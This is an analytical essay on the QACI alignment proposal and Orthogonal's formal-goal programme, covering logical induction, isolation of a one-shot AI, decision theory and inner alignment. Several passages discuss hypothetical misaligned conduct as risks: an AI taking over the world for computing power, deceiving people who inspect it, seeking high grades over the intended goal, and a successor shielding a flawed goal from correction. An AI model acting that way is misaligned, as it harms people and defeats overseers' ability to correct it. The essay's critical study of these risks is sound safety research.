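The obvious improvement is to involve more people. An early version of QACI suggested using many intervals with different users who work together. A group could also share one interval, and a single Cindy can phone anyone during her week. The critic wanted a social process that most people could reasonably trust to define the AI's goal, instead of one person's reflection. Cindy's expression can describe any procedure she can state exactly, so QACI could refer to such a process if one existed, but she or the team would have to design it.

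### What happens to the simulated Cindys?

The AI can estimate Cindy's reply without simulating her, but a detailed simulation might give the best estimate. If simulated people can have experiences, switching one off at the end of an interval may amount to killing someone. Readers raised this early on, and one suggested saving all the Cindys so they could live in the good future the AI is supposed to bring about. Leake agreed and added that the AI could also recompute them later, because the process is deterministic. If Leake were the user, Leake would probably accept these deaths for a better chance of saving the world.

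That consent covers only one person. An interval contains a whole world, so a sufficiently detailed simulation would include everyone else on Earth. Simulating eight billion people for a million weeks would create about 150 trillion years of human experience, including a great deal of illness and grief. Almost none of these people would have agreed to it or even know about it. An AI that simulated only Cindy and her room would avoid most of this, but the simulation would be less accurate whenever she went out or called a friend.

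Leake's first post on QACI argued that an aligned AI would deal with the risk itself, since it would care about its own computations as much as about the rest of the world. This defence doesn't apply to the later one-shot design. According to Leake, the one-shot AI cares only about finding a high-scoring output, not about the world it is in. Cindy's scoring function could penalise cruel simulations by the AI's successors, but because it scores only the output, it has no effect on what the first AI computes while searching. Any limit on simulations run during that search would have to come from the AI's designers.

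## What would an AI do with a goal it cannot compute?

The formula gives each action a definite score, but no machine could calculate it. The machine would have to run whole universes from their first step, and even with unlimited time it couldn't list the always-halting programs that Loc needs. The AI therefore has to guess which action scores highest.

### Guessing what someone is thinking

Leake defends this with an example about the characters in the dialogue. In all the universes that begin simply and eventually lead to the room where Shinji is talking with two colleagues, is Shinji more likely to be thinking about his father or about the Pope's uncle? Answering literally would require working out the whole history of the universe from the Big Bang to that room. But anyone who knows Shinji can answer in a second, because they already know a great deal about how that history turned out.

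One character objects that people can guess about Shinji because they are human like him, whereas the AI is not. The reply is that the AI could ask people, so it should be able to guess at least as well as they do. Leake doesn't expect the AI to need much human help, and offers this argument only to show that reasonable guesses are possible.

The proof covers less than QACI needs. An isolated AI can't ask anyone before it acts, so it can rely only on its observation blobs. Shinji's thoughts at one moment are also far easier to guess than the result of thousands of years of deliberation. But the AI only has to compare actions, and some comparisons are easy. The thousandth Cindy's function would almost certainly rank a cure for malaria above a new plague, even though nobody can say what she would write. Comparing two excellent designs for a successor is much harder, since the ranking may depend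 on details of her function that nobody can foresee.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output when we know its program. The uncertainty is empirical if we need an observation to resolve it, for example when the program's input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. It is logical if we need only more time to think, for example when the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

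QACI turns nearly all of the AI's uncertainty into logical uncertainty. In Leake's account, the formula itself covers which universes exist and where in them we might be, leaving the AI with only logical uncertainty. What Cindy would write is then a fact about a mathematical expression, as fixed as a digit of π. The copy of Wikipedia in the observation blobs is a constant in that expression, so reading Wikipedia is a way to study the expression.

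Standard probability theory doesn't help here, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, then implies this fact, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, the reasoner would already know every score in QACI.

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time could assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another, while traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program whose running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a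 limited amount. If a share in "1 + 1 = 2" starts at 50 cents, for example, its price has to rise eventually, because otherwise a trader could buy one share a day after the proof appeared and make 50 cents on each without risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that its probabilities reflect patterns long before deduction settles the individual cases. Suppose that exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The algorithm learns to give the statements in each group probabilities that add up to about 3. Logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process" (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*). An AI with QACI's goal would similarly need to learn which kinds of notes lead to which kinds of scoring functions without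 following the chains to their end.

The theory also covers the expected value of an unknown number between 0 and 1, such as a QACI score. But the weights in the formula make every score tiny. If all the scores are near 10^(−40), an estimate with an error of 0.001 is useless for comparing them. The AI would instead have to estimate the ratio between two scores, or the probability that one action scores higher than another.

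The universes in the formula contain the AI, so some of its guesses may be about its own conclusions. For example, a statement could be true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day. Confidence in either answer that day would then be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such statements approach 50%, so self-reference alone need not prevent it from settling on a probability.

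### One guess on one day

In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake proposed approximating the goal with "something like logical induction". Leake was hopeful because even a human can make some helpful guesses about what the process would find. Logical induction models this kind of guessing well, but its guarantees are weak where QACI most depends on them.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it wastes resources, has no method for choosing which questions to work on, and has its good properties only in the long run. They also proved that there is no computable rule for how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1. Another of their theorems matters even more for an AI that acts only once. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero, because one bad day doesn't give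 any trader unlimited profits. If the AI gives its single answer on day 23, the theory allows that answer to be as bad as possible.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a trained predictor. It uses "computational uncertainty" to mean the predictor's uncertainty about statements it could in principle deduce. With probability above 1 − β, the predictor's estimate is within δ of the ideal one, and more computing power makes β and δ smaller. If the bound holds for two actions whose rescaled scores differ by more than 2δ, the predictor ranks them correctly.

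But an AI searching for the best action looks for the highest estimate rather than a typical one. If β is 1/1000 and the AI considers a million actions, about a thousand estimates may be off by more than δ, and the search favours the ones that are too high. Suppose that each of a million actions is really worth 0.5, and that the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The action with the highest estimate will then appear to be worth about 0.74, so the AI will choose it over a correctly estimated action worth 0.70. An AI can lower its estimates to allow for such errors, but it has to know accurately how unreliable the estimates are, even for the strangest actions.

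In the discussion of *the insulated goal program idea*, QACI's forerunner, one reader argued that people who reflect on their values may never reach a final goal, only a series of better approximations, each reliable for a limited range of situations. In the reader's view, an AI following such an approximation should be a mild optimiser, which avoids pushing the world outside that range. The only principled method the reader knew of was quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a set of ordinary actions. The one-shot AI instead looks for the highest score. A quantiliser would be safer against estimation errors, but it would hardly ever pick a working design for a superintelligence, since ordinary actions almost never include one.

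### The AI in Cindy's story

In the story of Cindy, the AI instead acts in the world from the start, while improving its guess. At first it has little idea what the expression in its goal evaluates to. As it becomes more capable, it works out that the answer probably depends on what a certain human would want. It builds a better version of itself, which takes over the internet and then the world, turns large uninhabited areas into computers, and scans Cindy's brain, all to improve its estimate of the utility function she would have returned.

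A brain scan can be evidence about a mathematical fact, just as a calculator's display can. We look at a physical object because we believe it behaves like the calculation we care about. The AI can learn from Cindy's brain if it is confident that the formula gives most of its weight to the world containing that brain.

One reader asked why this AI would be careful enough while taking over the world, and suspected that anyone who could ensure this would already have solved alignment. Leake replied that nobody needs to build in carefulness separately. The AI doesn't know what Cindy will choose, but it can guess that she would strongly dislike damage, so it should avoid causing any.

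Some invented numbers show how far this goes. The AI can seize resources at once and do great damage, or proceed carefully and lose a little through delay:

| Option | Cindy's function tolerates the damage | Cindy's function forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Seize resources at once | 1.00 | 0 |
| Proceed carefully | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The quick option is better only if the AI is more than 95% sure that the damage doesn't matter. Even a very uncertain AI would choose the careful option, so the argument doesn't depend on a precise guess about Cindy's values.

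This depends on the AI recognising damage before causing it, and on its having already worked out that the goal comes from a person. The sceptical reader replied that humans, whose goal is supposedly to make more humans, still built nuclear weapons and nearly destroyed the planet. Another reader correctly objected that people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible, but the example still shows that agents with strong reasons to survive can take terrible risks.

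Leake calls what the formula offers "eventual" alignment. Whether an unlimited optimiser would do good by maximising a given formal goal has an objective answer that doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. A sudden jump in ability therefore can't turn a good goal into a bad one. This still leaves a gap before the AI understands its goal. Leake suggests closing it by making the AI acquire its abilities in the right order, and perhaps by testing its guesses before releasing it. Presumably the AI should learn to understand people before it gains power over the world. Including a language model in the observations would help it understand people, but nothing in the formula stops it from gaining power first.

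An AI that maximises expected value can act without being sure that it has understood its goal, because it compares doing nothing with the alternatives. This answers the opposite worry, raised by a reader who had come to think the scheme workable, that the AI might sit still forever. If Cindy's function probably gives inaction a score of 0.1, because somebody else would soon launch a dangerous AI, then a plan with an expected score of 0.6 is better, however uncertain the details. Inaction would be the best choice only if the AI expected most of its plans to end in disaster, and an AI whose guesses are that poor probably should do nothing.

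### One output

In the 2023 design, the team decides in advance how to use the one-shot AI's single output, for example by running it as a Linux command. The AI's guesses can't harm anyone if they never leave the machine, so it doesn't have to be careful early on, as long as it is right by the time it answers.

QACI's formula scores an action the same whenever the AI outputs it, and more thought can only improve the expected result. An AI that only maximised this score would therefore think forever and never answer. The designers would have to limit its computation, which would also limit how good its guess could become.

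Leake argues that a one-shot AI loses nothing compared with a continuous AI, which keeps observing and acting, because its single action can be the code of a continuous AI. Leake thinks it will almost certainly do this. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the single decision could also be to run the same AI again with different inputs. Leake admits that an AI may need to be cleverer to think of this, but suggests giving it a prior that points towards designing another AI.

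The argument is correct about what the AI can output, provided that the output is long enough to hold the program, but it is much weaker as a claim about difficulty. A continuous AI can try something small, see what happens and correct its mistakes, while the one-shot AI has to design its successor without testing anything in the real world. A successor that crashes immediately would probably do little harm, and one with a good goal could repair many of its own faults. But a successor with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal from correction.

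The successor doesn't need to contain Cindy's finished scoring function. Leake suggests that the best output might be an AI that gathers computing power to work out the same question, which has the same theoretical answer whoever works on it. That successor would be in much the same position as the AI in Cindy's story, so the concerns about careful early behaviour would apply to it too. But the one-shot AI can design the successor to be careful, and has a reason to do so if Cindy's function would score a reckless one badly.

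### Who solves embedded agency and decision theory?

Embedded agency, the problem of reasoning as a part of the world, has no complete solution. Leake's plan leaves it to the one-shot AI, which has to find the output that does best when inserted into a world. Even an AI with no notion of its own place in that world can work out that a program it outputs will run on a physical computer, which others may attack or switch off. If that program is a successor AI that ignores this, it would score badly, so the one-shot AI has to design one that takes it into account.

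This simplifies the AI's task by replacing a philosophical problem about itself with an engineering problem about another system. The engineering problem may still be very hard, because the AI has to judge a system that will become more capable than itself. The AI can't predict everything that system will do, so it would need some general reason to trust it.

Decision theories disagree about which action is best when others can predict the choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A if it expects the AI to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Box B always contains $1,000. If Cindy's function changes the AI's output but leaves the boxes as they are, taking both boxes scores $1,000 higher. If it also changes every accurate prediction of that output, taking only box A yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The one-shot AI doesn't need its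 own decision theory, because it ranks the two outputs by whichever function Cindy supplies.

Leake was less sure about delegating decision theory than about delegating embedded agency, because a badly posed question could produce a successor with a merely convenient decision theory instead of the one people would endorse. With QACI, the people in the intervals can choose the decision theory, which settles how to score the output. But the AI has to guess their choice, and after long deliberation they may favour a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Their choice also doesn't govern how the AI decides which calculations to run next. The designers have to build that part themselves, and logical induction doesn't supply it.

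### How capable does it have to be?

A commenter under Leake's dialogue argued that all these constraints probably mean the AI has to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme works. The commenter wanted a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up just far enough to end the immediate danger. A friendly AI at that level could either solve the theory of self-improvement and build a successor, or use biotechnology or computer security to remove the threat directly. The commenter thought the direct route was much easier and safer.

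The switch to scoring actions partly addresses this objection, because a weaker system can output advice instead of a successor. But at low settings of the dial, the AI's guesses about Cindy's function are poor, and its advice is no better than an ordinary system's. At high settings, the guesses may be good, but the team has to contain a superintelligence while it thinks. A gradual start can work only if, at some setting, the AI understands Cindy well enough to be useful and is still weak enough to contain, and the formula doesn't guarantee that such a setting exists.

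### Isolation as an assumption

The one-shot AI has no concern for the world around it. Leake says that if it could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. It might also wreck its own hardware in the process, because it doesn't reason properly about being part of the world.

In the dialogue, nobody tells the AI that its formula refers to the world it is in. This offers little protection, because the observation blobs are supposed to include the AI's own code and a full explanation of the plan. An AI that can guess Cindy's deliberations could surely use these to work out which world it is in.

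Leake therefore requires that the output be the only means of steering the world that the AI can predictably use. This is weaker than perfect isolation, since a computer's heat and power draw are harmless if the AI can't exploit them. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI becomes more capable, because the AI may find uses for effects that its designers consider meaningless. The proposal doesn't explain how to meet the condition. Leake's list of open problems includes isolating the AI and, as an alternative, making it care about its side effects. With that alternative, the AI would need a goal about the world as well as the output, which would give up some of the narrowness that was supposed to make it easier to build.

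Isolation also ends when the risk is greatest, after the AI has stopped and the team runs its output on a machine connected to the rest of the world. That output may be a program that no human can check.

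## What is formal-goal alignment, and how far has the programme got?

QACI supplies a goal, but somebody still has to build an AI that pursues it. In May 2023 Leake set out a plan for both, called formal-goal alignment, as the strategy of a new research group, Orthogonal. Like the earlier insulated goal-program, the plan has two parts. The first is to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and QACI is the group's best candidate. The second is to design an AI that takes any formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it in the kinds of world we probably live in.

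### Working backwards from survival

Leake reached this plan by what the group calls backchaining. The researcher starts with an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives superintelligence, and works back to what somebody would have to build. Questions that the story doesn't need answered can wait, and Leake's examples are what shape human values have and what GPT-4 wants.

One reader objected that these were exactly the questions worth answering, since the danger comes from creating a mind that wants the wrong things. QACI doesn't need to answer the first, because its formula contains no theory of values and leaves that work to Cindy. The second is harder to set aside, because Leake expects that strong goal-directed agents can emerge from current AI methods in ways that don't let anyone choose their goals. If so, the goals of a model like GPT-4 matter.

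Leake expected the plan to save fewer than half of possible futures, perhaps fewer than a tenth, but thought these would be most of the futures that survive at all. Leake also thought that regulation could gain a few years at most, and that publicity about the danger might draw governments into the race.

### Why write the goal in mathematics?

One alternative is to define the goal in terms of a concept found inside a trained AI, such as its concept of a human being. Leake objects that an AI's concepts change as it learns. Suppose that engineers in 1780 had built an AI to keep the amount of caloric in a room low, caloric being the fluid that many chemists then thought heat was. Once the AI discovered that heat is the motion of molecules, its goal would no longer refer to anything, and its behaviour would depend on accidents of its design. A mathematical expression, by contrast, keeps its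 value when the AI revises its theory of physics. In a later exchange, Leake added that informal definitions leave a superintelligence free to pick whichever values make its job easiest.

A critic replied that mathematics isn't fixed either, since philosophers still argue about its foundations. This seems a small problem for QACI, because what a program prints after a given number of steps is the same under rival foundations. Which programs can be proved to halt on every input may differ, and Loc does rely on such programs, but the disputed ones are exotic and unlikely to be those that read a laptop's disk. The critic's larger point was that people and AI systems both keep changing, so alignment has to be a continuing process. QACI provides for that only if Cindy's function specifies it.

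Other readers doubted that morality can be written as a formula. One wrote that their moral judgement relied on recognising fuzzy features, which nobody could compress into simple mathematics. This would be a strong objection to a formula that listed moral rules, but QACI's formula refers instead to a person who can use their fuzzy judgement during the interval.

### The agents that nobody has seen

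The plan concerns very powerful agents that each pursue one coherent goal, and some readers doubted that a generally capable system would take this form. In 2023 Leake attributed the absence of such agents to survivorship, arguing that in any world where somebody built one without aligning it, everybody died, so nobody there is left to see that such agents are possible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start out 50% confident that strong agents are easy to build and 50% confident that they are hard. If they are easy, 80% of worlds like ours would have built one by now, and if they are hard, 10% would. Suppose also that every world that builds one dies, so 20% of the easy worlds and 90% of the hard ones survive. By the ordinary rules of probability, finding ourselves alive should lower our confidence that strong agents are easy to build from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.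 Under the strict survivorship argument, it should stay at 50% because we couldn't have observed anything else.

In this strict form, the argument would also support claims that are clearly false. A chemist could claim that some common kitchen mixture destroys the planet, and explain that chemists exist only in worlds where nobody has mixed it. Leake later took a middle position. Our survival is some evidence, in this view, but we should update on it less than we would if we could live through a takeover and observe it.

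Even the milder version of the survivorship argument only weakens a piece of evidence against strong agents. It gives no positive reason to expect them, and one critic pointed out that plenty of people expected them soon without any argument about other worlds. Survivorship also explains only why we haven't seen lethal systems. If coherent agents were easy to build, weaker ones should appear first, and people would survive to observe them. Since 2023, language models have begun to carry out long tasks on their own, which is better evidence for Leake's expectation than the survivorship argument was.

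Leake's second reason for not stopping at AI that only answers questions is that even a harmless assistant can help somebody write the code for a dangerous agent. This is correct, but it only shows that the world needs some protection against dangerous agents, and that protection might not have to be another agent. Leake doesn't object to using language models as tools in the design work, and has suggested that the group might eventually ask the large AI companies to join it.

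### People and money

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* dates the group's public announcement to 19 April 2023. In *Orthogonal*, Leake described a non-profit based in Europe, with QACI as its main agenda and several researchers who intended to work on it full time. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years" and hoped to run a fellowship if funding came in. Leake also promised caution about exfohazards, information that does harm when it spreads beyond the people who hold it, and described unlisted posts, which readers can open only with the link, as a reasonable default.

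Leake had started on a $30,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, listed for February 2023, to spend six months on independent research in formal alignment and agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists two later awards to Orthogonal from the funder Jaan Tallinn, totalling $713,000: $438,000 through a programme called Lightspeed Grants and $275,000 as an advance grant. The fund's own reviewers recommended nothing further, but they took the Lightspeed money into account, so their decision is weak evidence of what they thought of the research.

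One private donor gave Orthogonal $15,000 and explained why under the announcement. The donor had at first dismissed the group as too similar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation whose view of AI risk Leake largely shares, and expected it to reach the same dead end. After reading the main posts, the donor still gave Orthogonal "a pretty low chance of making a difference" but found enough original ideas in them to be worth pursuing.

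### From a random file to a user's beliefs

When Leake and Persson published their formalisation in 2023, they believed it had "most critical details filled in". It appears to be the latest full mathematical version of QACI. Leake then worked on a successor, QACI 2, which would drop the random file and define the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. This would shorten the formula, but the definition would also fit other things, such as the computer's power supply, so the formula would need further tests to single out the person, as PreDCA does.

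Leake did not pursue QACI 2 for long. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* argues that too few people study which goal an AI should have. In the discussion of that post, Leake named QACI and a newer idea, the epistemic state prior, as Orthogonal's notable attempts. Leake thought the newer idea had superseded QACI 2.

Leake's *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024) responds to the malign-prior problem, which Leake had come to regard as a central problem in designing a goal. It describes a chatbot that, every second, outputs what it predicts a long deliberation by the user's earlier self would add to the conversation. The deliberation runs in a loop, much like Cindy's calls, but the AI identifies the user from the conversation instead of from a file.

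The AI's hypothesis about the user can be false, as long as it fits what the user has typed and describes somebody who, if given power, would hand it back to the physical user. This requires less of the prior than QACI, which needs our actual universe, or a very close match, among its hypotheses. The danger is a hypothesis that imitates the user perfectly until it can do damage.

Leake's remedy is to put the weights on what the user believes, and no longer on programs that could have produced the user's words. Each statement gets a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the user believes it at that point in the conversation. Suppose the user gives these:

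| Statement | Belief |
|---|---|
| If a < b and b < c, then a < c | 0.99 |
| The Moon is smaller than the Earth | 0.95 |
| The Earth is smaller than the Sun | 0.95 |

The AI should infer that the user probably also believes that the Moon is smaller than the Sun. For a perfectly consistent user, the chance that at least one of the three statements is false is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.11, so their belief that the Moon is smaller than the Sun has to be at least 0.89. But a perfectly consistent user would already be certain of every theorem, and real users aren't, so the prior has to allow for some inconsistency. Leake therefore imposes only a few exact rules, such as that the beliefs in a statement and in its negation sum to 1, and otherwise has the prior favour beliefs that come closer to obeying the other laws of probability. Another condition sets how many bits of information the user's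 beliefs are likely to contain. A user who is hiding their real intentions until they can act on them would presumably need a stranger and more complex set of beliefs than one who has been sincere all along, and so would get less weight.

This is a sketch, and Leake calls the mathematics mostly "pseudomath". Leake also noticed that the proposal might end up back where it started, since weighting rules of inference by their complexity closely resembles weighting programs by their length. It also gives up QACI's best feature, that a program can check a gigabyte of noise bit by bit, because no comparable check exists for a belief. The user now talks with the AI while it runs, which brings back the risk of manipulation that QACI avoids by placing the interval in the past. Leake reduces this risk by giving most of the influence to the user as they were when the conversation began.

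### Is anyone still working on it?

Leake still defends the aim of writing extrapolated volition as mathematics and hasn't disowned QACI. When somebody suggested letting an AI find QACI from an informal description, Leake asked whether they had first tried to formalise it by hand, because people had "barely tried". Leake thinks such a formula reduces the choice of goal to a much smaller problem of psychology, which is finding one reasonable person who would keep their values under reflection. This holds only if the formula locates that person, and Leake's move to a new prior suggests doubts about the current prior.

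There is little on the public record after that. In April 2026 the post on epistemic states was still Leake's newest on LessWrong. In March 2026 Leake still had the title of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and the group's donation page still carried Leake's founding announcement, almost unchanged. There is no sign of new research in 2026 and no notice that the group has closed. The lack of new posts is weaker evidence that work has stopped than it would be for most groups. According to *the QACI alignment plan*, the research appears mainly on Orthogonal's own website and Discord server, and Leake has unlisted some older posts because of concern about exfohazards.

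### Would an easier target be a better test?

A reader of the 2023 strategy wanted to see the method applied first to problems that might be easier, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) and diamond maximisation (making as much diamond as possible). The exercise uses diamond because nobody cares about having it. Diamond also seems simple to define, so a failure would show that the difficulty lies in giving an AI any goal about the physical world.

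Leake's collaborators replied that maximising diamonds is harder than alignment and is the wrong goal to aim for. They argued that it requires a lasting physical definition of diamond, whereas QACI needs only a file with a causal link to a person. QACI does give that person the power to decide, but the group wanted that anyway. If the people in the intervals wanted diamonds, QACI would give the AI the goal of maximising them.

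The reply explains why diamonds would be a poor stepping stone towards QACI, but QACI still needs a test. A team could run one without defining any physical substance, by building a toy universe with a short random file and a simple machine that replies to it, then calculating every weight in Loc. If the honest address took 12 bits in the chosen programming language, a 24-bit file would leave a clear margin over masks. An ordinary computer can go through every 24-bit program, since there are only about 17 million. The test couldn't show that the search works in our universe, but it could expose errors in the rules. Leake and Persson give small examples of their notation but no test of this kind.

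Corrigibility is more an alternative to QACI than a step towards it. Leake considered a scheme in which a superintelligence obeys a weaker AI that has an informal understanding of QACI, but objected that this would require solving corrigibility. Anyone who had solved it, Leake argued, could make the superintelligence corrigible to a human directly and ignore QACI, at least at first.

### Flaws in an elaborate scheme

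Security engineers assume that a system contains undiscovered flaws and add backup defences. One critic argued that even people convinced that the design was sound should likewise doubt their conclusion, and should prepare the world's infrastructure and institutions for misaligned AI before launching anything.

QACI has many parts that could contain flaws. If a scheme has 20 independent parts and each is 95% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. The published formula does contain errors, in its earliest-match rule, its function for futures and its round-trip condition. Each error looks repairable, but Leake and Persson thought this version was nearly complete.

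A good reply is that readers can find such errors only because the formula is exact. A proposal in ordinary language may have just as many gaps, but no notation to check. Exactness helps only if people check the formula, though, and few have. A commenter on Orthogonal's founding announcement regretted how little discussion its research attracted, and guessed that the technical content put readers off. Some posts are also unlisted, which makes the problem worse.

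Leake is also wary of other people's fragile schemes. One reader suggested pausing a powerful AI while it thinks about QACI and looking inside it for the concept. Leake found this "really wonky", because somebody would have to stop the AI after it understood the concept but before it could deceive whoever looked.

### The missing half

Nobody knows how to build an AI that takes a formal goal and reliably pursues it. The post on epistemic states assumes a "magical" device that returns a high-scoring answer and optimises for nothing else. One critic concluded that everybody would be dead before an AI was powerful enough to carry out QACI.

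The same critic preferred to proceed in small steps, with each generation of AI aligning a slightly more capable one. If each of 32 steps makes the AI 50% more capable, the total gain is about 430,000-fold, while a drift in values of 0.1% per step adds up to only about 3%. The 0.1% figure is a guess, and no one has a way to measure it. Leake would add that a goal defined through one AI's concepts may not carry over to the next.

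Inner alignment is the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its designers intended. In Leake's programme, this means building an AI that really maximises the formula in a practical amount of time, without some part of the AI taking over and pursuing another aim. Leake expects this to be much easier than the usual problem because the goal is formal and fully general. The first reason seems doubtful. A formal goal defines success exactly, but nobody can write an expression into a trained neural network and be sure that the network will pursue it.

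A system that accepts any goal would also accept a terrible one, so a solution would be dangerous if someone misused it. Leake has warned that progress here could be an exfohazard, meaning information that becomes harmful if it spreads. Orthogonal would therefore be less willing to publish this work than any other part of the programme, even though it most needs outside criticism.

### Would training produce the intended goal?

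The most obvious way to build the missing half today would be reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model trained this way might learn to pursue the goal the grader is meant to measure, or to seek high grades for their own sake.

The second habit would be a serious problem for QACI, because no grader can calculate the true score of an action. A team could train a model only on an estimate of that score, and a model that had learned to maximise its grade would aim at the estimate, including its errors. The team might instead train on thousands of small formal goals with computable values and hope that what the model learned carried over to QACI. During that training, a model that maximises the expression would behave exactly like one that maximises the recorded grade, but the two would behave differently on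 QACI, where the only grade is an estimate.

More varied training might not help. It should favour habits that work across many goals, but seeking high grades would work across all of them, and so would maximising whatever expression is in the input.

Experiments on today's models may not settle the matter either. Leake has argued that we can learn little from current AIs about powerful optimisers, which would act before anyone could study them. If that is right, a reassuring result in a small model would be weak evidence about a system strong enough to pursue QACI.

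Orthogonal's strategy calls for a new design whose goal is explicit from the start, rather than a language model trained in the hope that its goals turn out well. For example, such a system might run a hand-written search that reads the formula, estimates the score of each action and picks the action with the highest score. But the search would need good guesses about what Cindy would write, and the only known source of guesses that good is a trained model. If training had taught that model to produce guesses that graders liked rather than accurate ones, the search would choose actions using the wrong scores.
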